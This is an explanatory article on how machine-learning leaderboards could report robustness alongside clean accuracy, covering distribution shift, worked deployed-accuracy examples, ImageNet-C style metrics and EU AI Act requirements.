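# Ranking machine-learning models by robustness as well as accuracy

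## Accuracy, robustness and model rankings

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input into a prediction using a rule learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. In classification, a common task, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, with a label that gives the correct answer. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels of a set of examples called the training data. Since a model could fit those examples by memorising them, developers hold back part of the data as a test set and count the model's correct predictions there. Clean accuracy is the share of correct predictions on unaltered test data from the same source as the training data.

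Researchers use such scores to rank models. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reduces the practice to one trick: split the data, allow anything on the training part, and rank the models on the test part. Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components of such a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset with a standard split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that lists the models by score. In MNIST, a well-known example, the model has to name the handwritten digit in a small grey image, and the metric is accuracy. Current methods get about 99.87% right, so researchers regard the problem as more or less solved. Leaderboard rank matters a good deal in the field because the case for a new method largely depends on beating the best earlier score.

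### What a test score supports

The score is an average. If a model f sees a test set D of inputs x with labels y, and the loss ℓ is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, its measured error is

R̂(f) = (1/|D|) · Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

and its clean accuracy is 1 − R̂(f). What developers usually want is the expected error, the average over all the data that the same source could ever produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the measured error is a fair estimate of it. The test data must be independent of the models, which rules out training on them. The items must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution. And there must be enough of them.

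Adding test items reduces only sampling error. If a model answers 90% of 1,000 items correctly, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way; with 10,000 items, it is about 0.6 points. Both margins apply only to new data from the same source. Adding more items from that source does not show how accurate the model would be at another hospital or in another season.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, collect cases where this gap had consequences. One model for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays owed its performance to incidental details such as hooks at the edges of the images. Test images from the same source contain the same hooks, so clean accuracy cannot show whether a model relies on the hooks or the lungs. Another model matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, but in a field study in Thailand it could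 not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor lighting. Clean accuracy still matters. Freiesleben and Grote treat good performance under training conditions as a prerequisite for robustness, and a model that fails on familiar data has little performance to maintain when conditions change.

### Closed and open environments

The vocabulary for what may change after training comes largely from *Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022). Zhou calls an environment closed if the classes, features, data distribution and objective all stay as they were in training, and open if any of them may change. The paper's running example is a monitor that diagnoses forest diseases using sensors among the trees.

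New classes can appear after training, such as a disease caused by an invasive insect that has just reached the region. A classifier limited to its original labels will get every case of the new disease wrong, so Zhou asks for a model that can flag an unknown class, let a person name it, and learn it from a few cases without retraining on all the data.

Features, the separate measurements that make up an input, can disappear or be added, as when a sensor's battery runs out or somebody installs a new sensor. Zhou notes that losing a feature can badly degrade performance, although losing a class does no harm. If the old and new sensors have nothing in common and never ran at the same time, no method can use experience with the old set to help with the new one.

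Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it meets in use. For example, developers might build the monitor from summer readings but want it to work all year. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which uses Zhou's four headings to test a neural network for tabular data, separates two forms of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not. Cold readings might become more common, for instance, but still indicate the same diseases. In concept shift, the relation itself changes, so a reading that used to indicate one disease now indicates another.

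The objective can change too. At first the forest's managers want accurate monitoring and deploy many sensors; once accuracy is high enough, they want to keep the system running on as little energy as possible. Unlike a dead sensor or a change of season, this change may leave every prediction exactly as good as before. Zhou points out that a model which is optimal on one measure may not be optimal on another, so a changed objective can reorder models without any of them getting worse.

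According to Zhou, simulating the changes in advance and training on the results works only if people know, or can at least estimate, what will change and how, and in most practical tasks they do not. Testing has the same weakness, because testers can alter the data only in ways that somebody has thought of, and an open environment may change in other ways.

### The changes that "robustness" can refer to

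Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change. Researchers calculate it from perturbed accuracy, the share of correct answers after such a change. The changes they consider vary widely.

The simplest kind of alteration is random corruption, such as noise in a signal or an object that hides part of another. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is chosen for its effect on the model. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the well-known example of a small sticker that makes a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and Freiesleben and Grote describe noise, invisible to people, that makes a model label a mole as a malignant tumour with high confidence. Random noise tests a typical case, whereas an attacker searches for the worst one, so a model that handles random noise well may still fail against an adversarial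 perturbation of the same size.

Natural distribution shift is a change in the data that arises without artificial noise or an attacker. Freiesleben and Grote give the examples of changes in lighting, camera resolution and the mix of patients. They also include shifts that the model causes, as when a bank uses a model to decide on loans and applicants adjust their behaviour to its criteria.

For language models, the natural counterpart of a slightly altered image is a reworded prompt. Hornischer suggests treating two prompts as similar when they are synonymous, so a robust model should behave similarly on both. Models often fail to do this. *Position* (2026), a critique of state-of-the-art claims, cites evidence that paraphrasing a benchmark's questions or reordering the answer options can substantially lower scores without changing the meaning.

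Agents are language models that act by calling software tools, such as a booking service or a file system. They face another kind of change, because a tool can fail while the user's request stays the same. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) lists everyday examples, including outdated documentation, fields renamed by a provider and service timeouts. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), randomly rejecting even one tool call in ten noticeably lowered performance at every level of difficulty.

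Even "robust to tool faults" is too coarse a description, because agents can detect some faults much more often than others. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected single faults into multi-step tasks for six models. Some faults produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. With another, the call appeared to succeed but returned a plausible wrong value. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a silent one. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% figure overstates how often they caught the silent fault. Testing these agents only on timeouts would have overestimated their robustness to tool faults.

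### Why the change needs a name

"Robustness" has never had a single meaning. Zhang, Liu and Suen (2020), in *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition*, tabulated 13 studies from 1992 to 2018 with "robust" or "robustness" in their titles, and found that the term meant, among other things, tolerance of mismatched training and test conditions, the ability to learn from few examples, the discovery of new classes, and resistance to attack. Among later surveys, *A.I. Robustness* (2022) calls the notion "ill-defined", and *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) reports that research communities' understandings of it overlap only a little.

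Freiesleben and Grote offer a solution that does not require everybody to study the same change. They divide a robustness claim into four parts: the target, which should stay stable; the modifier, which changes; the domain, which fixes the range of changes; and the tolerance, which is how much the target may move. For a model that detects COVID-19 in X-ray images, a complete claim might be that its accuracy (target) falls by no more than three points (tolerance) when the images come from a different scanner (modifier), for any of five named scanners (domain). The claim might cover every scanner ever built if it specified no domain, and nobody could check it without a tolerance. The right tolerance depends on the use, and Freiesleben and Grote would allow a clinical system much less movement than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

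A proof by Hornischer suggests that "robust to small changes" is not specific enough. Suppose a digit classifier must keep its answer under every change below some fixed size, on every realistic image. Take one image that it labels as a 2 and one that it does not, and suppose a chain of realistic images connects them, each differing from the next by less than the fixed size. The label 2 must then carry over from each image to the next until it reaches the last, which contradicts the assumption that the classifier does not label that image as a 2. The classifier can avoid this contradiction only by labelling every image as a 2 or none. Such a chain is plausible for images but not certain, and Hornischer's main theorem replaces this assumption with more general principles about robustness and trustworthiness. When such chains exist, no useful classifier can have a fixed safety margin around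 every input. Either the margin must vary from input to input or the guarantee must be probabilistic, and Hornischer finds the probabilistic option more promising.

### A robust model and a stable ranking

Authors also call a ranking "robust" if the order of two models stays the same when the other models, the test items or the weights change. This property, ranking stability, is different from the robustness of the models. If every model on a leaderboard lost 20 points of accuracy in fog, their order would not change, but none of them would be robust to fog.

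The reverse also happens. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models on a set of history questions by accuracy, time and length, then averaged each model's three ranks. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude-3-Opus, although neither model's measurements had changed. They found similar flips in 44 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test.

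Weights can have a similar effect. *BenchScope* (2026) recalculated a composite ranking built from six benchmarks under 10,000 random sets of weights, and the leader changed in 38% of them. The choice of test items also matters. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) projects that a ranking of agents would have a reliability of about 0.44 (1 is perfect) if all the tasks came from one benchmark, and 0.75 if the same number of tasks were spread over nine. But the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out that the order of image classifiers has carried over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, even where their accuracies have not.

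To include robustness in a ranking of four hypothetical models, a tester could run each model on the same images twice, first unaltered and then with a fixed amount of random noise added.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Perturbed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 |
| B | 86 | 74 |
| C | 80 | 76 |
| D | 40 | 39 |

The ranking reverses between the two columns, from A, B, C on clean accuracy to C, B, A on perturbed accuracy.

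## Why a comparison should report robustness

### Accuracy in use

Clean and perturbed accuracy put models A, B and C in opposite orders, so a buyer who has to pick one needs to know how often the model will meet noisy images. Suppose a share p of the images in use are noisy and the rest are clean. The accuracy to expect in use, or deployed accuracy, is then

deployed accuracy = (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × perturbed accuracy

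For model A this is (1 − p) × 90 + p × 60, or 90 − 30p. The same calculation gives 86 − 12p for B, 80 − 4p for C and 40 − p for D.

| Share of noisy images (p) | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 87 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 39.9 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 80 | 78 | 39.5 |
| 0.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 39.1 |

A and B tie when 90 − 30p = 86 − 12p, so p = 4/18, or about 0.22. B and C tie at p = 6/8, or 0.75. A is the best choice below 0.22, B between 0.22 and 0.75, and C above 0.75. D is never the best choice, although noise lowers its accuracy by only one point, the least of the four. When one model is better on clean images and the other on noisy ones, the share of noisy images at which they tie is the accuracy gap on clean images divided by the sum of the gaps on clean and noisy images. For A and B, that is 4/(4 + 14).

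A leaderboard sorted by clean accuracy corresponds to p = 0. Anyone who chooses from it assumes either that the model will receive hardly any altered inputs or that such inputs would not change the order. If the most accurate models were always the best on altered inputs too, there would be no break-even points and the second column would not affect the choice. Only testing can show whether real models follow this pattern.

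The formula's most obvious assumption is that the buyer knows p. A rough range is often enough, since B is the best choice for every value from 0.3 to 0.7. If p varies with the season, only its average over all the inputs matters, because the formula is linear. A buyer with no idea of p can still compare how far each model could fall behind the best one, which is at most 4 points for B, 10 for C and 16 for A. An attacker is a bigger problem, because someone who finds A easier to fool than B will send A more altered images. The value of p then depends on which model the buyer deploys, so a break-even point calculated with one p for both models no longer applies.

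The formula also assumes that the tested alterations resemble the real ones. Suppose the images in use are altered by fog instead of noise, and that A gets 80% of the foggy images right and B gets 74%. A's deployed accuracy is then 90 − 10p and B's is 86 − 12p, so A is ahead at every value of p. A buyer who relied on the noise test and expected half the images to be altered would choose B and get 80% right, when A would have got 85%. The formula can handle several alterations, with a separate share and accuracy for each, but each one needs its own test. Even a realistic noise test can mislead if noisy images differ from clean ones in other ways. For example, if most of the noise comes from night-time photographs, the scenes will probably differ too.

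Finally, the formula counts every error equally. If an error on a noisy image costs k times as much as an error on a clean one, the quantity to minimise is

(1 − p) × clean error + k × p × perturbed error

With k = 5, the break-even between A and B drops from 0.22 to about 0.05, and the one between B and C drops from 0.75 to 0.375. Errors within one condition can also differ in severity. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting mistake from a deleted file. When these differences are large, the buyer needs to know which errors each model makes, and neither accuracy column shows this.

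### Users who want different things

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, use economics to argue that a ranking by accuracy is a poor guide for many of the people who read it. They write about natural language processing, the branch of machine learning that deals with text. In economics, utility is the benefit a consumer gets from a good. They define one utility function for the practitioners who use models and another for the leaderboard, which they treat as a consumer too. They admit this is unorthodox, but it lets them compare the two functions directly.

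A leaderboard's utility function depends only on a model's rank, while a practitioner's depends on accuracy, size, speed, energy use, robustness and other qualities. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume little about the practitioner's function except that improving one quality while the others stay fixed never makes the practitioner worse off. That is enough to show where the two functions differ. Resisting adversarial perturbations or coping with unfamiliar text makes a model worth more to a practitioner but doesn't raise its rank on ordinary test data. Practitioners also differ in what they value, so no single ranking can satisfy all of them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore want leaderboards to require the relevant statistics, so that readers can re-rank the models by their own weights or filter out those that fail a requirement. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) presents a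 platform built along these lines, with a combined score called the Dynascore whose weights users can change.

Users may need different models even if they have the same goal. Suppose two buyers each want whichever of the four models will be most accurate in deployment. One runs a photo booth with controlled lighting and expects noise in 5% of images, so A is the better choice, with 88.5% accuracy against 85.4% for B. The other runs roadside cameras and expects noise in half of the images, so B is better, with 80% against 75% for A. If the comparison listed only clean accuracy, both buyers would choose A. If it also listed perturbed accuracy, each could choose the right model without having to agree on a ranking.

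It is unclear how many users accuracy rankings fail. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call their work an opinion paper and do not survey practitioners. Ma and colleagues state that accuracy rankings are misaligned with what most users want, but they infer this from the same economic argument. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking people what they would pay to halve a model's response time, or inferring preferences from the models people actually use, though usage figures are seldom public. The case for reporting robustness requires only that some users care about it and cannot work it out from clean accuracy.

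However, the same argument supports reporting memory or energy use just as well as robustness, and those are easier to report. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention robustness in their criticism of leaderboards, but the statistics they list as examples in their recommendation are training time, model size, response time and energy efficiency. To report robustness, a leaderboard's organisers would first have to agree on which changes to test.

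### What developers work on

Rankings also affect which models developers build. If developers put their effort into whatever raises their rank, and robustness does not raise it, they will put less effort into robustness than users would like. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim that brittleness is a common side effect of rewarding only test performance, though they do not claim that leaderboards necessarily encourage brittle models.

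Their main evidence concerns model size. They describe a task on which a very simple model gets 78% accuracy, an older neural network 81% and the leader 92%. A small model with about 85% accuracy might suit many users, but the leaderboard gives developers little reason to build one. They see this pattern in SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where most leaderboard submissions are large models with accuracies above 85%.

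Developers also respond to pressures other than leaderboards. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster and keeps 97% of BERT's language understanding, and its developers built it without a leaderboard that rewarded compactness. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite this example themselves and conclude that practical demand already gives developers some incentive to make models compact, which leaderboards could strengthen. Demand presumably encourages robustness too, since a developer whose customers complain about errors on noisy images has a reason to fix them.

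The SNLI leaderboard reported model size but did not use it in the ranking, and most submissions were large anyway. This is one uncontrolled example, but it suggests that reporting a quality in a separate column helps users choose models without doing much to change what developers build. A stronger incentive would require robustness to affect the ranking, or at least to determine which models qualify for it.

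Stronger incentives also encourage developers to tune models to the test set. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that developers can do this through repeated submissions even when the test set is private, although some researchers consider the worry overblown. The same could happen with a robustness test. If the noise in the hypothetical test were fixed and public, a developer could train on exactly that noise and raise perturbed accuracy without making the model any better in fog. Dynaboard partly addresses this by running each submitted model itself and using the same version on every dataset, so developers cannot submit a different one for each test. Its operators can also run old models on datasets added later. Neither measure stops developers from training for a type of alteration they know will be tested.

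### Testing outside normal conditions

Older branches of engineering routinely run separate tests for abnormal conditions. Rabanser and colleagues reviewed practice in aviation, nuclear power, cars and process control before designing their own measures for AI agents. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires tests of aircraft sensors at extreme temperatures and under turbulence and vibration. The aim is graceful degradation, which means that performance declines gradually as conditions get worse instead of collapsing. Average performance in normal operation cannot show whether a system will decline gradually or collapse.

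Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this tradition to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The operating envelope is the conditions the claim covers, including the intended users, the expected inputs and any attacks. The evidence is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same, and a change to the model, a prompt or a connected tool requires new tests of whatever it affects. On this view, the perturbed-accuracy column extends the envelope from clean images to noisy ones.

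The analogy is limited because engineers can list the temperatures and vibrations that an aircraft sensor will meet, and physics constrains what happens between the tested points. No comparable list exists for an image classifier in an open environment. A good model also does not guarantee a reliable system. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed in isolation, so a ranking of language models would not have predicted the mistake.

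The deployed-accuracy formula lets good performance on clean images make up for bad performance on noisy ones, whereas a requirement in safety engineering usually sets a limit that nothing can offset. Rabanser and colleagues follow that practice by leaving safety violations out of their overall score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. A buyer who requires at least 70% accuracy on noisy images would rule out A, even for a site where only one image in ten is noisy and A has the highest deployed accuracy. Both methods use accuracy on noisy images, but they can lead to different choices, and the buyer has to decide whether frequent small gains can make up for poor performance in rare bad conditions.

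### What EU law requires

In the European Union, some developers will have to produce evidence on robustness even if their customers don't ask for it. The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers certain listed uses, such as biometric identification, and AI in certain regulated products. The core duty, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is to design these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The article sets no numerical threshold. It also requires the systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. The next paragraph of the article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so the Act splits what machine-learning researchers usually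 call robustness between robustness and cybersecurity.

The duty to disclose is stricter for accuracy than for robustness. Article 15 requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to declare only its accuracy levels and metrics. Under a broader rule on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, together with any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The phrase "including its metrics" follows only "accuracy", so on a plain reading a provider must state a level of robustness but may choose how to express it.

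If model A were part of a high-risk system and noise were a foreseeable condition, its provider could hardly state its 90% accuracy in the instructions without also stating the effect of noise. But the instructions go to deployers, the organisations that use the system, and the Act does not require the provider to compare it with its rivals. Two providers could test different kinds of noise and report robustness levels that can't be compared. Article 15 partly addresses this by requiring the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions, which they say earlier work had largely neglected.

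None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Parliament and Council gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

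Those standards would be the most natural place for a common robustness metric. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for separate specifications on accuracy and robustness. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company following a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, but only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. No such standard appears to exist for robustness yet. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the major European standards, and none of them, published or in draft, has robustness in its title.

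The drafting plan also seems to have changed. An earlier draft, numbered prEN 18229-2, covered accuracy and robustness together, and ISS, Serbia's standards institute, records that comments on it closed on 6 January 2026. That number now belongs to a draft on transparency. Accuracy has become a separate part, and DIN, the German standards body, gives its start date as 4 August 2026 on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page. Providers can meanwhile use ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, but it does not by itself give them the legal presumption. For now, the law supports reporting robustness but does not specify which measure to report.

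### Cost and false reassurance

Testing robustness costs money. In the hypothetical comparison, one noise test doubles the number of runs, and ten alterations at three strengths each would mean 31 runs per model instead of one. Artificial noise is cheaper to test than new photographs because the tester can reuse the original images and labels. Photographs from a new hospital or a new season need new labels, which cost money to produce.

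A shared platform can do much of the work of robustness testing for developers. Ma and colleagues report that submitting a BERT model for sentiment analysis to Dynaboard takes about ten lines of code, after which the platform runs the tests. Somebody still pays for the computing, but developers don't each have to set up every test. This matters most for small teams, which would otherwise have to pay for robustness tests or report no robustness results.

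The deployed-accuracy formula can also show when a test is not worth running. Suppose nobody has measured perturbed accuracy yet, and A leads B by 4 points on clean images. B can lead by at most 100 points on noisy images, so the break-even share of noisy images is at least 4/(4 + 100), or about 3.8%. If the share in use is lower than that and all errors are equally serious, no result of the noise test could make B the better choice. With a one-point lead, the limit falls to about 1%. The test is therefore most useful when models have similar clean accuracy, as those at the top of a leaderboard often do.

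False reassurance is harder to deal with. Users may assume that a high robustness score covers changes that nobody tested. Ma and colleagues acknowledged that their fairness measure might give people a false sense of fairness, but included it because they preferred an imperfect metric to none. Their robustness measure is also narrow. At launch it focused mostly on typing errors and small paraphrases, so users could learn little from a high score about how a model would handle other changes, such as text from an unfamiliar profession.

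Leaving the column out does not remove the risk, because users can misread clean accuracy in the same way. Someone who sees only "90%" may well assume that it holds for noisy images. But using an imperfect metric rather than none is safe only if it does not lead people to a worse choice, as it did in the fog example. The buyer would have picked A from clean accuracy alone, but trusted the noise test and lost five points.

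The best available remedy is to name the tested change in the column heading, so a buyer who expects fog can see that a figure for noise does not apply. Different changes should also have separate columns, because averaging the results for noise and fog would hide that A is better in one and B in the other. Some readers will still overgeneralise, and a buyer who does not know which changes to expect cannot tell which column to use.

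## How robustness is turned into a score

To score a model's robustness, a tester chooses how to alter the inputs, sets the strength of the changes, runs the model on the altered inputs and picks a formula that reduces thousands of answers to one number. Each choice can affect which model ranks first, but a buyer who sees only a column heading such as "accuracy under noise" can't tell how strong the noise was or which formula the tester used.

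### Building the test

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies these steps to image classifiers. It starts with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that models sort into 1,000 classes, and uses 15 ways an image can deteriorate. Three are types of noise and four are types of blur, such as that from a moving camera. The weather group consists of snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, and the digital group consists of changed contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted the list varied enough that a better score would indicate a general gain in robustness.

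ImageNet-C applies each corruption at five levels of strength, from barely noticeable to severe enough to ruin the picture, which gives 75 altered versions of the same set of test photographs. Using several levels matters because a single one may not show which models are more robust. If the fog is very thin, every model does about as well as on clean images, and if it is thick enough, every model fails.

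The tester takes a model that has never trained on these corruptions and records its error rate on the clean images, E_clean, and on each corruption c at each strength s, E_c,s. This gives 76 error rates per model, which each measure combines differently.

### Average perturbed accuracy

The simplest measure is the mean of the 75 perturbed accuracies:

average perturbed accuracy = (1/75) · Σ (1 − E_c,s), summed over all c and s

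*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a set of public leaderboards, uses this average for its corruption lists. For example, we can add the earlier fog results to the hypothetical comparison of models A and B. A gets 60% of the noisy images and 80% of the foggy ones right, so it averages 70%. B gets 74% right in both cases, so its average is also 74%.

A plain average treats every corruption as equally common. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as they do in the real world, but their benchmark gives all 15 the same weight. Four of the 15 are types of blur, so blur makes up 27% of the score, even for a fixed camera that is never out of focus. The weights can determine which model ranks higher. If fog were three times as common as noise, A would average 75% and B would still average 74%.

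### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are also harder than others. Fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of errors depends heavily on the hard corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012:

CE_c = Σ E_c,s (model) / Σ E_c,s (AlexNet), each summed over the five strengths

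The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE_c, usually given as a percentage. Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scores 76.7.

The choice of baseline can affect the ranking, even though any baseline puts the corruptions on a common scale. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into a plain average error. Suppose instead that the baseline is wrong on 80% of noisy images and 25% of foggy ones. A's errors are 40% and 20%, so its corruption errors are 40/80 and 20/25, or 50% and 80%, with a mean of 65%. B is wrong on 26% of both, which gives 32.5% and 104%, with a mean of 68.25%. A ranks first, although B has the lower plain average error, 26% against 30%, because dividing by the baseline's large error on noisy images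 shrinks B's advantage there.

Published values are also hard to compare unless the testers used the same files and AlexNet figures. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and reports the plain average error next to the mCE.

### Measuring the loss instead of the level

Neither perturbed accuracy nor mCE measures how much of its performance a model keeps. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative version of the corruption error, which subtracts the clean error first:

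relative CE_c = Σ (E_c,s − E_clean) (model) / Σ (E_c,s − E_clean) (AlexNet)

The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. On this measure, ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. ResNet-50 has a much lower clean error (23.9% against 43.5%) and also makes fewer errors on corrupted images, but its error rises a little more when images are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that gains in accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE. Some other designs did better, such as DenseNet-121, which has a relative mCE of 92.8 despite a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6%).

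The subtraction puts accurate models at a disadvantage, because they have further to fall. AlexNet cannot lose more than 56.5 points of accuracy, while ResNet-50 can lose 76.1. Dividing instead of subtracting corrects for this:

robustness ratio = perturbed accuracy / clean accuracy

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) used ratios of this kind to compare 326 image models. To make the robustness scores depend less on clean accuracy, the paper divided three other accuracies by each model's clean accuracy: accuracy under attack, on ImageNet-C, and on images from other domains, such as sketches. The results for models A to D are as follows.

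| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Perturbed accuracy (%) | Fall (points) | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0.67 |
| B | 86 | 74 | 12 | 0.86 |
| C | 80 | 76 | 4 | 0.95 |
| D | 40 | 39 | 1 | 0.975 |

D ranks first on the ratio, although it gets most images wrong with or without noise. Its accuracy also falls least, so it would rank first on the relative corruption error too. The ratio is least precise for models with low clean accuracy, such as D, because dividing by a small number magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 noisy images, D's 39% has a margin of error of about three points, so its ratio could be from about 0.90 to 1.05 even if its clean accuracy were known exactly.

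### Agreement before and after a change

A tester can ignore the correct labels and check only whether the model gives the same answer before and after the change:

agreement = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[f(x′) = f(x)]

Here D is the test set, x′ is the altered version of input x, and the bracket equals 1 when the model's answers for x and x′ match and 0 otherwise. The test needs no labels, so it can run on any images the buyer has collected.

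Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second dataset, ImageNet-P, to measure whether a model's answer stays the same under very small changes to a picture. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, the picture slowly slides sideways or tilts. The flip probability is the share of pairs of neighbouring frames on which the model's answer changes. In the noise sequences, where the frames do not follow a motion, the answer on each frame is compared with the answer on the clean image instead. When the picture gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had a flip probability of 15.6%.

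The two accuracies don't determine agreement. Out of 100 images, A gets 90 right when clean and 60 when noisy. At least 50 must be right both times, and at least 30 must change from right to wrong, so its agreement is between 50% and 70%. For D, the possible range is 0% to 99%. D might keep nearly all of its answers, or it might get a completely different set of images right when noise is added. Its ratio is 0.975 in both cases, but a user who photographs the same object twice would find D much less dependable in the second case.

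However, a model can have high agreement simply because it repeats its mistakes. At the extreme, a model that gives the same answer to every input has 100% agreement under any change.

### Poor models with excellent scores

Dynaboard, a leaderboard platform for language tasks, scores robustness as the share of a model's predictions that stay the same after small edits to the input, such as typing errors. Ma and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer in the training data. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, this baseline scored 100 for robustness, because its answer never changes, but only 32.41 for performance. DeBERTa, the best language model in the comparison, scored 75.70 for robustness and 69.54 for performance.

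A baseline whose output varies can also score well on robustness. In question answering, Ma and colleagues tested a program that returned the whole passage instead of finding the answer in it. It scored only 5.99 for performance but 91.61 for robustness, above DeBERTa's 90.06 and just below the highest score, 91.64, which went to another language model, ELECTRA-large. Ma and colleagues knew that these baselines would look robust and included them as reference points. Their default ranking gives performance half the total weight, which kept both baselines well below DeBERTa.

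Such models score poorly on measures that count correct answers on altered inputs. D has a perturbed accuracy of 39%, the lowest of the four, and it would also have the worst mCE on this test. A model that always gives the same answer is right only on images of the class it names, which is one image in a thousand if the test has 1,000 classes of equal size. These measures are less effective against such a model when one class dominates. If 95% of a set of X-rays showed healthy lungs, a model that always answered "healthy" would have 95% perturbed accuracy, and the tester would have to average the accuracies of the separate classes to reveal the problem.

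A tester can solve the problem by measuring the share of all images that a model gets right both before and after the change, because D can't score above 39% on that measure. Restricting the agreement test to images that the model first got right does not solve it, since D could still keep up to 39 of its 40 correct answers. A tester can also set a minimum clean accuracy and calculate the ratio only for models that reach it. A minimum of 70% would remove D and leave C in first place.

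These remedies all bring accuracy back into the score, but perturbed accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a model can do well on it mainly by being accurate in general. One alternative, effective robustness, compares a model's perturbed accuracy with the perturbed accuracy expected from its clean accuracy. The simplest safeguard is to print clean accuracy beside the ratio. Multiplying the two gives perturbed accuracy, so readers lose no information and can see why D's ratio is so good.

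### The worst case over a set of changes

Averages suit changes that arise by chance. Tests of adversarial robustness have to allow for an attacker's choice, so they count an image as correct only if the model gets it right under every change in a set Δ:

robust accuracy = (1/|D|) · Σ min 1[f(x + δ) = y], with the minimum over all δ in Δ

If Δ contained just the noise and the fog from the earlier example, A's robust accuracy, the share of images it gets right under both, would be between 40% and 60%, and B's would be between 48% and 74%. The exact figures depend on how many images each model gets wrong under both noise and fog, so the tester needs the result for every image, not only the averages.

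Like perturbed accuracy, this measure does not reward degenerate models, and D cannot score above 39%. Its drawback is that it treats rare and common changes alike. An image counts as a failure even if the only change that makes the model misclassify it would almost never occur without an attacker. A buyer concerned only with bad weather would therefore learn more from an average over the changes.

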